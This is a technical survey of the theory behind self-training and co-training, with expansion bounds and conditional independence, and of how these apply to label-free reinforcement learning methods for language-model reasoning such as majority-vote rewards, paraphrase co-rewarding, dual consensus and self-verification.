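It assumes that fewer than a third of the examples in each class have a wrong pseudo-label, that c is above 3, and that training finds the best trade-off between matching the pseudo-labels and giving neighbours the same answer. The value of c in the formula also can't exceed 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. With 15% errors in every class, the cap is about 6.7, so c = 6 is allowed.

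In the dog example, the formula gives 0.4 × 15% = 6%. If μ is 5% instead of zero, it adds 2.4 × 5% = 12%, and the limit becomes 18%, which is higher than the pseudo-labels' 15% error rate. Training won't necessarily do harm, since 18% is only an upper limit, but the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. That guarantee disappears once μ reaches 3.75%. A percentage point of μ raises the limit c times as much as a percentage point of wrong labels.

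The cap on c also means that the guaranteed reduction in error is proportionally larger when the pseudo-labels are more accurate. If errors are spread evenly over the classes and μ is zero, the best possible bound is 2e²/(1 − e), where e is the pseudo-label error rate. This guarantees an error rate of at most 2.2% when 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but only about 26% when 30% are wrong.

### Tests on images

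Wei and colleagues looked for expansion in images from BigGAN, a neural network that generates pictures. Photographs in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours, so the researchers searched the images the generator could produce. A classifier for ten kinds of object mislabelled about 6.3% of the generated images. About 20% of the images had an almost identical neighbour that was mislabelled, with pixel values differing by 0.024 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The mislabelled set therefore had a neighbourhood about three times its size. After self-training with a consistency term, the new classifier classified 67% of these mislabelled neighbours correctly.

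This supports the idea for natural-looking images, although it measures the neighbourhood of one set and the theorem needs expansion for every small set.

Another experiment separates the effect of the pseudo-labels from the effect of consistency. A classifier trained on plain handwritten digits scored 57.3% on digits with coloured backgrounds. Training on its pseudo-labels for the new images raised this to 60.7%. Adding a term that favours consistent predictions under small changes to the image raised it to 79.8%, and further refinements raised it to 93.8%. On some other pairs of datasets, the pseudo-labels accounted for more of the improvement.

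Majority-vote training has no such term, since nothing in its reward makes the model answer neighbouring questions alike. Rewarding agreement across paraphrases comes closer to what the theorem requires.

### Learning with no labels at all

Wei and colleagues also prove a theorem that doesn't use pseudo-labels and looks closer to label-free reinforcement learning. The learner has no information about the classes except their number, and it searches for the classifier whose output changes least often when an example is transformed.

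A classifier that puts everything into one class never changes its answer, so the theorem needs a constraint that forces every class into use. Let R be the share of examples on which some transformation changes the classifier's answer. Each predicted class must then cover more than max{2, 2/(c − 1)} · R of the examples. If every set of up to half a class expands by some factor c above 1, and the smallest true class is large enough compared with μ, the error is at most

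max{2, c/(c − 1)} · μ.

With c = 6 and μ = 1%, the error bound is 2%, a strong result for a method that uses no labels. But as the two-worlds argument implies, the bound holds only up to renaming the classes.

Renaming is a serious problem for a reasoning model. If the classes are "correct response" and "incorrect response", swapping the names rewards every wrong response and penalises every right one. In label-free reinforcement learning, only the pretrained model's tendency to be right can determine which group is correct.

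The constraint also matters because majority-vote training doesn't include one. The constraint is meant to exclude solutions like the near-constant answers in some of Shafayat and colleagues' longer runs.

### Guarantees for simpler data

Stronger guarantees are possible for data of a known shape. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studies two classes that form round clouds, placed symmetrically on either side of the origin. If the starting classifier's error is below a fixed threshold, self-training on unlabelled points gets as close as desired to the best possible classifier. Labels are needed only to get below that threshold, so the number required doesn't depend on the final accuracy wanted.

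The starting classifier must be more accurate than the word "weak" suggests. For bell-shaped clouds, the error threshold in the proof is less than 0.2%. Constants like this are usually much stricter than practice requires, but the theorem doesn't show that starting at 30% or 40% error would be good enough.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, study a misleading cue, such as colour, that correlates with the class in the labelled data but is random in the unlabelled data. They prove that entropy minimisation on the unlabelled data removes the classifier's reliance on the cue if the genuine signal forms well-separated clusters and the starting classifier is fairly accurate and relies on the cue only a little.

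They also show how the same procedure can strengthen the cue. In one example, the classifier is already right and almost certain about most inputs but unsure about a small group. The confident inputs have almost no effect on training because their entropy is already close to zero, so training mostly responds to the uncertain ones. Putting more weight on colour is an easy way to raise the classifier's confidence on those inputs. Good initial accuracy is therefore not enough, because there must also be inputs of intermediate confidence that pull the classifier back towards the signal.

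GRPO is similar because only questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree affect the update. Training would reinforce a superficial habit that resolves these disagreements, even if the model answered most other questions correctly. This is only an analogy, because Chen and colleagues' theorem and examples concern linear classifiers.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Self-training can also move step by step from data a model handles well to data it doesn't. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a classifier on labelled digits rotated by up to 5 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Without adaptation it scored 31.9%. Self-training directly on the most rotated digits gave 33.0%, and self-training on pooled unlabelled digits from all angles gave 38.0%. Self-training through the angles in order,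 with new pseudo-labels at each step, gave 87.9%. The digits at each step were only slightly more rotated than those before, so most of the classifier's new pseudo-labels were correct.

In the general case, Kumar and colleagues' bound on the error at least doubles with every step, so a bound of 0.1% reaches about 100% within ten steps. They also construct examples in which the error itself grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. However, if each class follows a Gaussian distribution and the initial classifier is good, the classifier can stay optimal at every step.

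The definition of a small step matters for reasoning. In a variant of the experiment, Kumar and colleagues left out the intermediate angles and gradually mixed in more of the strongly rotated digits. The overall mix changed just as slowly, but the classifier scored only 33.5%, about the same as with direct self-training. Each digit has to be close to one that the classifier already handles, and changing the proportions gradually doesn't ensure this.

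A curriculum that simply adds a growing share of hard questions resembles this failed variant. It should work better if the hard questions are extensions of easier ones. Logic puzzles come close to this ideal, and Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, which get harder as the number of people increases. Their model, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, judged its own responses several times and then trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected response. This differs from a majority-vote reward, but the labels still come from the model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, at the best setting tried for each row:

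| Training | All puzzles (2–8 people) | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| 2–5 people mixed, one round | 41.1 | 16.7 |
| 2–3 people only, two rounds | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8 | 20.6 |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 with gold labels | 53.3 | 29.8 |

Going from easy to harder puzzles beat mixing them by 3.7 points. Much of that gain may come from the extra round of training, because two rounds on the easiest puzzles alone did almost as well. The remaining 1.5 points are within the variation that Qi and colleagues report, so the curriculum itself added little. Gold labels in the second stage added much more. Training on puzzles with two or three people roughly doubled accuracy on puzzles with six to eight, so something the model learned from easy puzzles did carry over to hard ones.

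Shafayat and colleagues were more cautious and trained only on the easiest third of a set of mathematics problems. Collapse came much later than on the full set, and accuracy rose about as high as it did when training with gold labels on all the problems. One way they identified easy problems was by the size of the majority, which requires no gold labels. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) analyses curricula mathematically, assuming that all the models in question rank the levels of difficulty in the same order. It describes the theoretical understanding of such curricula as limited.

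### Questions as examples

To apply expansion to reasoning, one can treat each question as an example and its final answer as its class. "How many positive divisors does 60 have?" and "How many positive integers divide 60?" then belong to the same class, 12. If rewording is the only permitted change, separation fails only occasionally, when a careless paraphrase alters the meaning.

Expansion is the problem, because rewording a question only leads to other versions of the same question. The class of questions with the answer 12 includes how many edges a cube has, how many months are in a year and how many divisors 60 has, but no chain of paraphrases connects these questions. Each class therefore consists of a huge number of tiny, disconnected groups.

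If the model gets the question about 60 wrong in every wording, those wordings have no neighbours outside their own set, so their expansion factor is 1, and the theorem requires more than 3. If the model is wrong in only a few wordings, its correct answers to the others can outweigh the wrong ones. Consistency across paraphrases can therefore correct mistakes caused by the phrasing, but not those caused by the mathematics. How much a model can gain depends on how often its majority answer changes with the wording.

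Changing a number does reach new questions, but it breaks separation, as the step from 60 to 61 shows. If the allowed transformations included such edits, nearly every question would have a transformed version with a different answer, so μ would be close to 1 and the theorem's upper bound on the error would exceed 200%.

A few edits avoid both problems. The numbers 72, 84, 90 and 96 also have 12 divisors, so replacing 60 with one of them gives a new question with the same answer. But finding these numbers requires counting divisors, and the count is what is in doubt. Edits that change the answer in a known way are easier to find. Asking for a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the answer by 100, and a program could convert the answers before comparing them. Such edits would extend the island a little without connecting it to others.

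### Responses as examples

The conditions are more likely to hold if an example is a question paired with one response, and its class is whether the response is correct. There are then only two classes, and responses to different questions can be neighbours, for instance because they apply the same rule. The conditions then require correct responses to resemble each other more than they resemble incorrect ones.

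Correct solutions are often worded less like each other than like incorrect ones. When counting the divisors of 60, a correct solution computes (2 + 1)(1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 12, and a flawed one that overlooks the square computes (1 + 1)(1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 8. The two can be identical except for two numbers. Another correct solution lists the divisors in pairs, 1 × 60, 2 × 30 and so on, and shares almost no text with the first. If permitted changes included replacing any single number, most correct solutions would be one step from an incorrect one. Safer changes, such as renaming a variable or swapping two independent steps, preserve correctness but leave the correct solutions in separate groups that these changes don't connect.

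It might be better to look for neighbours in a model's internal representations of responses, if sound solutions lie close together there. Some indirect evidence suggests that models can tell sound solutions from unsound ones. Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model judged its own puzzle solutions better than chance, and its verdicts were more accurate when its repeated judgements agreed strongly. But training a 1-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts lowered its accuracy in three of the four settings tried, and even a 27-billion-parameter model struggled to check solutions.

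*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) takes a more direct approach by training a separate classifier to distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. Part of its motivation is that a response can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Comparing final answers would count such a response as correct, although it probably resembles the flawed ones.

Expansion requires that responses with wrong labels have many correctly labelled neighbours, so being able to tell sound solutions from flawed ones is also not enough. In Grandvalet and Bengio's test with a boundary through the middle of both clusters, a classifier could learn the boundary from labels, but the unlabelled data contained no information about where it was.

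For a wrong majority vote, those neighbours would have to come from other questions. When 8 wins the vote on how many divisors 60 has, every rollout that overlooked the square factor gets a reward, so the closest neighbours on the same question all have the same wrong label. But the same mistake may lose the vote on an easier question, such as how many divisors 12 has. 12 also has a square factor, but a model is more likely to list its six divisors correctly, in which case the rollouts that overlook the square get no reward. If the mistake loses more often than it wins, and the model treats it as the same mistake on both questions, the correct labels can prevail. If it wins nearly everywhere, the rollouts that make it have almost no correctly labelled neighbours.

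This fits Zuo and colleagues' finding that training turned some wrong majorities into right ones, but it doesn't establish that expansion was the reason. None of these results measures expansion for reasoning, and Wei and colleagues checked it only for images. Researchers could run a similar check for reasoning by sampling many responses to questions with known answers, picking a measure of distance between responses, and counting how many correctly rewarded neighbours the wrongly rewarded ones have. They would use the known answers only for the measurement. A language model can produce as many responses as the check needs, so the hard part would be choosing a distance that reflects the reasoning and not just the wording.

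The theorem's limit on wrong labels could also be a problem, because it applies to each class separately. At the start of TTRL's training on AIME 2024, 92% of the rewards were accurate, but only about 13% of the responses were correct. If slightly more than half of the wrong rewards went to correct responses, over a third of the correct responses would be mislabelled and the theorem would not apply, even though the overall error rate of 8% seems well within the limit.

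Even if the conditions held at the start, they might not last. Wei and colleagues assume a fixed population of examples, but reinforcement learning changes how often the model gives each response. If the majority answer is wrong, training on it makes correct responses rarer and so less likely to outvote it.

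## Co-training and independent views

A wrong majority answer is hard to correct when all the similar responses have the same wrong label. Co-training, a classical relative of self-training, corrects errors by using two descriptions of each example, with a classifier that uses only one description providing labels for a classifier that uses only the other. If the two descriptions lead to errors for unrelated reasons, an initial classifier barely better than chance is enough to learn from. Several groups have looked for a second description in reasoning tasks, but most of the candidates lead to the same errors the model already makes.

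### Two views of a web page

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted a program that recognises the home pages of university courses. The words on a page form one view, x₁, and the words in the links that point to it form another, x₂. Their theory makes two assumptions about these views:

- Each view is sufficient. Some rule f₁ gives the true label from x₁ alone, and some rule f₂ gives it from x₂ alone.
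- The views are conditionally independent. Among course pages, the words on a page give no help in predicting the words in its links, and the same holds among all other pages.

Learning starts from a weakly useful predictor h, which looks only at x₁. Write f for the true label, with 1 for a course page and 0 for anything else. For some ε above zero, h must satisfy

Pr[h = 1] ≥ ε and Pr[f = 1 | h = 1] ≥ Pr[f = 1] + ε.

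So h has to label pages as course pages reasonably often, and a page it labels this way has to be more likely than average to be one. Suppose 22% of all pages are course pages, the word "handouts" appears on 10% of pages, and 40% of the pages with that word are course pages. Labeling every page that contains the word as a course page is then a weakly useful predictor with ε = 0.1, although it misses about 82% of the course pages.

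Blum and Mitchell's Theorem 1 states that such a predictor and a supply of unlabelled examples are enough to learn f₂ to any desired accuracy. It assumes only that the views are conditionally independent and that f₂ belongs to a class of rules that some algorithm can learn from randomly mislabelled data.

### Why a weak guess is enough

The proof treats the guesses from one view as noisy labels for the other.

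1. Apply h to the first view of every unlabelled example, and attach its guess to the second view as a label.
2. Let p be the share of examples that are positive, c the share that h calls positive, and q the share of those that really are. Then h mislabels a share α = 1 − qc/p of the positives and a share β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p) of the negatives.
3. By conditional independence, the guess is related to x₂ only through the true label. Every positive x₂ therefore has the same chance α of a wrong label, whatever words it contains, and every negative x₂ has the same chance β. To a learner that sees only x₂, the errors are random noise.
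4. The two rates add up to α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)). Since c and q − p are both at least ε, and p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the sum is at most 1 − 4ε².
5. Most noise-tolerant algorithms expect equal noise in both classes. If α is below β, the learner can flip a random share (β − α)/(1 − α + β) of the positive labels to negative, which makes both rates β/(1 − α + β). (If α is the larger one, it flips negative labels instead.) The common rate is below ½ exactly when α + β is below 1, and the algorithm can then learn f₂.

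α and β are not known in advance, so Blum and Mitchell's learner tries many amounts of flipping and compares the resulting rules on fresh noisy data, weighting both classes equally.

Suppose half of the pages are course pages, h is right 60% of the time on both kinds, and "syllabus" appears in the links to 50% of course pages and 10% of other pages. Then α and β are both 0.4, and their sum is 0.8. Of the pages that h labels as course pages, 60% are, so the word appears for 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% of them. It appears for 26% of the pages that h labels as other pages. The noise shrinks the difference from 40 points to 8, a factor of 1 − α − β = 0.2, but the word is still more common among the pages labeled as course pages. Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many examples, which is practical because they need no labels.

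Without independence, a learner can draw the opposite conclusion from labels that are still 60% accurate. Suppose that all the course pages h misses have "syllabus" in their links. The word then appears for only 14% of the pages that h accepts and 46% of those it rejects, so a learner would treat "syllabus" as evidence against a course page. More unlabelled examples would reinforce this error.

Learning can tolerate a lot of random label noise as long as α + β stays below 1. With the "handouts" predictor, α is 0.82 and β is about 0.08, so learning still succeeds even though most course pages have the wrong label. Wei and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the errors to be random, but it allows fewer than a third of each class to be mislabelled.

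Sufficiency matters less than independence. Blum and Mitchell also allow the two views to disagree on some examples. If the classes are balanced and f₁ and f₂ agree on 90% of examples, the factor of 0.2 above falls to 0.16, so the learner needs more data, but nothing else changes.

### Agreement and its trivial solutions

We can also see the value of two views by drawing a line between a page's text and its link text whenever the two occur together. Connected texts must have the same label. If the views are independent, each text pairs with many others, and the lines eventually join all the positives into one group and all the negatives into another. If the two views are always identical, each example stays in its own group, so labels don't spread.

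So independence nearly determines the labelling. Blum and Mitchell remark that four labellings make the two views agree perfectly: the true one, its reverse, "everything is positive" and "everything is negative". The bias in h selects the true one. A reward for agreement alone would score all four equally, and the constant labellings correspond to a reasoning model that gives one answer to every question.

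Blum and Mitchell tested the method on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, of which 22% were course pages. They gave it 3 labelled course pages and 9 labelled others. In each of 30 rounds, one classifier for page text and one for link text each labelled the four pages it was surest about, one as positive and three as negative, and both then trained on the enlarged set. These are the error rates in per cent, averaged over five random splits:

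| Training | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

The combined error fell by more than half, but the experiment has no comparison with ordinary self-training on a single view, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having two. The link classifier barely improved, perhaps because links contain so few words. Blum and Mitchell also suggest that their independence assumption probably doesn't hold exactly, because it would make learning so easy, even though different people write a page and the links to it.

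### Weaker conditions

Theorem 1 says little about the back-and-forth procedure in the experiment, in which both classifiers keep changing. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, came closer by proving that agreement itself limits error. If the views are independent given the label, two classifiers can agree often only by both tracking the label, since nothing else connects them. With plenty of unlabelled data, let d be the share of cases in which the first classifier disagrees when the second predicts a given class. If d is below ½ for every class, the first classifier's error on each class is at most

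d/(1 − 2d).

For 10% disagreement, that gives at most 12.5% error. The guarantee holds only up to renaming the classes, as in Wei and colleagues' label-free theorem, so Dasgupta and colleagues use a few labelled examples to determine which name belongs to which class.

The bound holds for every pair of classifiers of limited complexity at once, including pairs that training has selected for their agreement. Training directly for agreement is therefore safe when the views are independent. Majority-vote training also rewards agreement, but Wang and colleagues' collapsed runs suggest that repeated rollouts don't meet the independence condition.

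*Bootstrapping* (Abney, 2002) found that real language data violate conditional independence. The assumption is also stronger than necessary, because it covers every pair of classifiers that the two views could support, but a guarantee only requires limiting the dependence between the predictions of the two classifiers in use. Abney proved that disagreement between the two classifiers still bounds their error when this dependence is below a certain limit.

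*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) drops the independence assumption. It instead requires that whenever the classifiers are confident about some of the positive examples, a sizeable further share of the positive examples has one view that is already classified confidently and one that is not. The confident view can then provide a label for the other, so confidence spreads to more examples. The expansion theorem for deep networks uses a related idea with neighbours instead of views. In exchange for dropping independence, the paper assumes that the classifiers are never confident and wrong, as reasoning models often are.

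Co-training may not require a second view. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, analysed two different learners that see the same data and label examples for each other. The learners can improve if they differ enough relative to their error rates. But each round makes them more alike, and the improvement stops when they no longer differ enough.

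For reasoning, then, the two sources need only be independent enough that, conditional on the right answer, an error by one does not make the same error by the other much more likely.

### Repeated samples from one model

The easiest candidate for a second view to obtain is another rollout. The model samples each rollout without seeing the others, so rollouts are independent given the question. But co-training needs the views to be independent given the right answer, across all the questions that have that answer. Under that condition, two rollouts are strongly related because they respond to the same question.

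Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where it has a misconception. Its average accuracy is 60%, the same as the weak guess about web pages. After a wrong first rollout, a second one is wrong 62.5% of the time, compared with 40% if errors were independent given the right answer. The rate is higher because a wrong first rollout makes it more likely that the question is one where the model has a misconception.

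In general, if e(x) is the error rate on question x,

Pr[both wrong] = (mean of e)² + variance of e across questions.

The variance term is zero only if the model is equally likely to fail on every question. In the example, the two terms are 0.16 and 0.09.

A majority vote does not reduce this variation between questions. In the example, a vote over many rollouts is almost always right on half of the questions and almost always wrong on the other half, so its accuracy is close to 50%, lower than that of a single rollout.

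The resulting noise is also the harmful kind from the "syllabus" example, because the errors are not random. A misconception about square factors produces wrong labels on questions with square factors, so a model that trains on those labels can learn the misconception as if it were a rule.

### Paraphrased questions

A paraphrase of a question is the closest thing to a second view in the classical sense, because each wording is enough to determine the answer. Errors on two wordings should be less correlated than errors on two rollouts of the same wording, but still far from independent, because paraphrasing exposes only mistakes that depend on the wording.

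*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this idea. In the first variant, Co-rewarding-I, a larger model (Qwen3-32B) rewords every question, and the model being trained answers each version eight times. The majority answer to each version then determines the rewards for the responses to the other.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over four mathematics benchmarks, computed from the published scores. The models were trained on either 7,500 questions from MATH or about 14,000 from DAPO-14k. "Pooled" means ordinary voting on the original and reworded questions as separate items, without exchanging labels. Co-rewarding-II is a variant with a slowly changing teacher.

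| Training | Qwen3-8B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.6 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 35.0 |
| Majority vote, pooled | 59.8 | 40.0 | – | – |
| Co-rewarding-I | 60.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 | 36.1 |
| Co-rewarding-II | 60.3 | 40.6 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
| Gold labels | 60.3 | 39.7 | 65.0 | 40.7 |

On MATH, Co-rewarding-I gained 1.7 and 2.0 points over plain voting. Adding the reworded questions to the training set accounts for more than half of that gain. Exchanging labels, which is the co-training part, added about 0.5 points for the Qwen model and 0.9 for Llama. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the results on individual benchmarks were mixed.

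Co-rewarding-I stayed stable on MATH, where plain voting collapsed, but it collapsed on DAPO-14k. Training for agreement between two wordings of a question would not have collapsed if the errors on them had been close to independent. Zhang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the MATH questions allow more varied rewordings. If so, how long the method delays collapse depends on how much the wording matters.

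One of the four benchmarks, the school word problems of GSM8K, also distorts the averages. Zhang and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-8B at 27.8% on GSM8K. It scored about 94% after their best run, compared with 87% after training with gold labels. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.3% for the same untrained model. The two baselines presumably differ because of prompts and answer formats, so most of the apparent gain on GSM8K is probably not new mathematical ability. On the other three benchmarks, the Qwen model trained on MATH averages 51.3% with gold labels and 49.2% with Co-rewarding-I.

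### An altered copy of the same model

Co-rewarding-II keeps the question unchanged and takes the labels from a teacher. The teacher is a running average of the model's past parameters, and it follows the current model more slowly as training proceeds. Its majority answer over eight rollouts is the label used to compute the rewards.

This variant was the most stable. On DAPO-14k, it beat plain voting by 3.5 points with the Qwen model and 4.0 with Llama. Yet its second source of labels is barely independent, since the teacher consists of earlier versions of the student and began with the same errors. The teacher does delay feedback. A new error takes many steps to reach the labels, so the model is less likely to reinforce its most recent errors. The teacher still has to be updated, however. When Zhang and colleagues froze it, the accuracy of its labels stayed flat, and on MATH the Qwen model's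 average fell from 60.3% to 58.5%.

Du and colleagues later retested both variants on DAPO-14k with eight benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, plain voting and Co-rewarding-I both averaged 50.2%, and Co-rewarding-II averaged 50.0%. The two variants kept a clear lead only for the Llama model, with 30.6% and 29.3% against 27.8% for plain voting. Du and colleagues trained plain voting at a third of the learning rate that Zhang and colleagues report, which may have postponed its collapse. Since the advantage shrank when the baseline trained more gently, the variants seem to protect against collapse rather than provide better information about the answers.

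Du and colleagues' own method, Dual Consensus, tries to make the copy differ on purpose:

1. The current model, called the anchor, writes 16 rollouts.
2. A copy takes one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens the anchor was surest about. This copy, the explorer, writes 16 more rollouts and is then discarded.
3. Let p₀(a) and p₁(a) be the shares of anchor and explorer rollouts that end in answer a. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁).
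4. Rollouts with this answer get a reward of 1. If the anchor's majority answer is a different one, rollouts with that answer get 0.5.

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. In the divisor question, suppose 60% of the anchor's rollouts and 10% of the explorer's answer 8, while 25% and 30% answer 12. The scores are 0.17 for 8 and 0.27 for 12, so 12, the correct answer, wins although it lost the ordinary vote.

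That depends on the explorer giving up the wrong answer more readily than the right one. Du and colleagues prove that their method beats majority voting, but they assume this condition in the proof. The unlearning step doesn't distinguish a popular wrong answer from a popular right one, so on a question where the anchor is mostly right, it pushes the explorer away from the right answer.

With Qwen3-8B, Dual Consensus averaged 50.9% over the eight benchmarks, 0.7 points above plain voting. With the Llama model, the gain was 3.6 points. Du and colleagues also removed one component at a time and measured the average over five benchmarks. Replacing the harmonic vote with the anchor's own majority vote lowered the average by 0.3 points, and dropping the half reward lowered it by 0.9. Using the explorer's rollouts in every update, instead of only when the model's answers were already fairly consistent,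 lowered it by 2.9. So nearly all of the benefit comes from the parts that stabilize training, and very little from the explorer's vote. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method reinforces a wrong answer when the anchor and the explorer both settle on it.

### A second model

Two models from different developers have different training data and designs, so they should be closer to independent than two copies of one model, but measurements suggest that their errors are still strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came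 from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

A small calculation shows what this does to pseudo-labels. Take two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions, and keep only the answers on which they agree:

- If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%. About 6% of the agreed answers are wrong.
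- If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, about 10% of the agreed answers are wrong.
- If they also tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 18%, the figure is about 16%.

Agreement is still informative in the last case, since 16% is much better than 30%. But the remaining errors are ones both models share, so further agreement between the models cannot reveal them.

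In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) train four models together, each from a different developer and with seven to nine billion parameters. For every question, each model writes 16 rollouts, and all 64 go into one vote. A model's votes count for more if its own answers are consistent. The winning answer sets the rewards for all four models, and each trains on its own rollouts. Yuan and colleagues justify the method by arguing that the models' biases cancel out on average. This argument assumes that the biases are independent, which they support by pointing to the models' different origins but do not measure.

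The comparison with training each model alone is fair in one important respect, because both methods use 64 votes per question. These are average accuracies in per cent on four mathematics benchmarks after training on 700 questions:

| Model | Trained alone (TTRL) | Shared vote, equal weights | Shared vote, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.31 | 39.74 | 40.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 36.96 | 37.44 | 38.48 |
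| InternLM3-8B | 39.65 | 39.54 | 39.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.00 | 25.09 | 25.51 |
| Majority vote of all four | 48.06 | 49.61 | 50.90 |

A shared vote with equal weights raised the average of the four models by only 0.2 points, and two of them did slightly worse than when they trained alone. Weighting each model's vote by its consistency on the question raised the gain to 0.9 points. The weights work because consistency was a good guide to accuracy in tests on MATH-500, but that relationship may weaken as training makes every model more consistent.

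Still, there is some evidence here that the models differ in useful ways. The vote of all four scored 48.70% before training. It fell slightly when the models trained alone and rose by 2.2 points when they trained together, and the shared labels were also more accurate throughout training. The two models that had scored lowest alone gained about 1.5 points each, while the other two gained less than 0.3. So the weaker models seem to learn from the stronger ones through the shared vote, which requires only that the models fail on partly different questions. Training together also reduces that difference, as Wang and Zhou's analysis would predict, because all four models train towards the same answers.

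Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, give up independence from the outset. Three small models answer each question in turn, in an order that changes between passes over the data, and each one sees the earlier answers. The last response, y_N, serves as the reference. For each earlier response yᵢ, the method computes how much it helps its own model to predict the reference:

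rᵢ = log p(y_N | x, yᵢ) − log p(y_N | x).

Each earlier model then trains on its own response with a weight of 1/(1 + exp(rᵢ/3)). A response with rᵢ = 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with rᵢ = −3 gets 0.73. Feng and colleagues describe this as a stronger correction for models that disagree with the group. But the training objective makes a model's own response more probable, so as written it reinforces the responses that disagree most. Only the last model in each round trains on the reference, so any improvement may come more from rotating the models' roles than from the weights.

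Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points after training on the same questions without labels. Feng and colleagues report larger gains than from supervised training or reinforcement learning with known answers, but those baselines were trained on 500 problems from a different collection, so the comparison favours their method. Their results don't depend much on diversity between the models, since two Llama models of different sizes both improved when they trained together.

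One of their measurements bears on whether models can correct each other. Three models each wrote several answers to a question, and every model then picked, from each set of answers, the one it gave the highest probability. In most cases, the best selector was a different model from the one that wrote the answers. A model can apparently recognise some errors that the writer can't, even if the two are far from independent. After training, the best selector's advantage over a single answer had shrunk by 26% to 40%, which would be consistent with the models learning from each other, becoming more alike, or both.

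### The same model as verifier

A model can also check its own answers. The vote uses only the final answers, while a verifier uses the reasoning, so the two could fail on different questions even though they share every parameter. They could also fail on the same questions, because a model that misses square factors when solving a problem may miss them again when checking the solution.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer questions and to verify answers. After a vote over 32 rollouts, the model judges up to eight of the responses that gave the majority answer. If it judges at most half of them correct, the question is left out of that update. The vote also supplies the labels for training the verifier. Responses with the majority answer are labelled correct and a response with the rarest answer is labelled incorrect, with equal numbers of each label.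 The model also learns to revise solutions that it has rejected.

Training a verifier on the vote's labels closely resembles the structure of Blum and Mitchell's proof, with the vote as the weak guess and the reasoning as the second view. If the vote's errors were random with respect to the reasoning, the verifier could become more accurate than the labels it learned from. But if the errors follow a recognisable misconception, the verifier will learn to mark reasoning that contains it as correct.

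The results suggest some of each. With Qwen3-1.7B, the verifier caught about 22% of the wrong answers at first and nearly 50% later, while rejecting only about 5% of the correct ones. So it learned to reject many answers that the vote kept labelling as correct, which is hard to explain if it merely copied the vote. The skill also carried over to other models' responses. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 58.6 to 70.0 points on RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges answers.

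Average first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL for the three models that Pan and colleagues tested. For Qwen3-1.7B, they also removed parts of the method:

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average first-attempt accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.1 |
| CoVerRL, verifier not trained | 33.4 |
| CoVerRL, no questions dropped | 34.6 |
| CoVerRL, complete | 36.9 |

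An untrained verifier was almost useless, so filtering alone doesn't explain the gain. Dropping questions with a small majority helped only briefly, because training soon made the majorities large everywhere. CoVerRL is therefore the best evidence among the single-model methods that a second source can add information and not just slow the collapse. The evidence is imperfect because CoVerRL used a looser limit on update size than TTRL, and part of the benefit may come from practice in revising solutions.

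Pan and colleagues report that their method's label accuracy rose to nearly 90% while TTRL's stayed around 70%, but some of this difference may come from discarding questions rather than correcting labels. If the majority answer is right on 70% of questions, a verifier that rejects half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones raises accuracy to about 82% on the questions it keeps.

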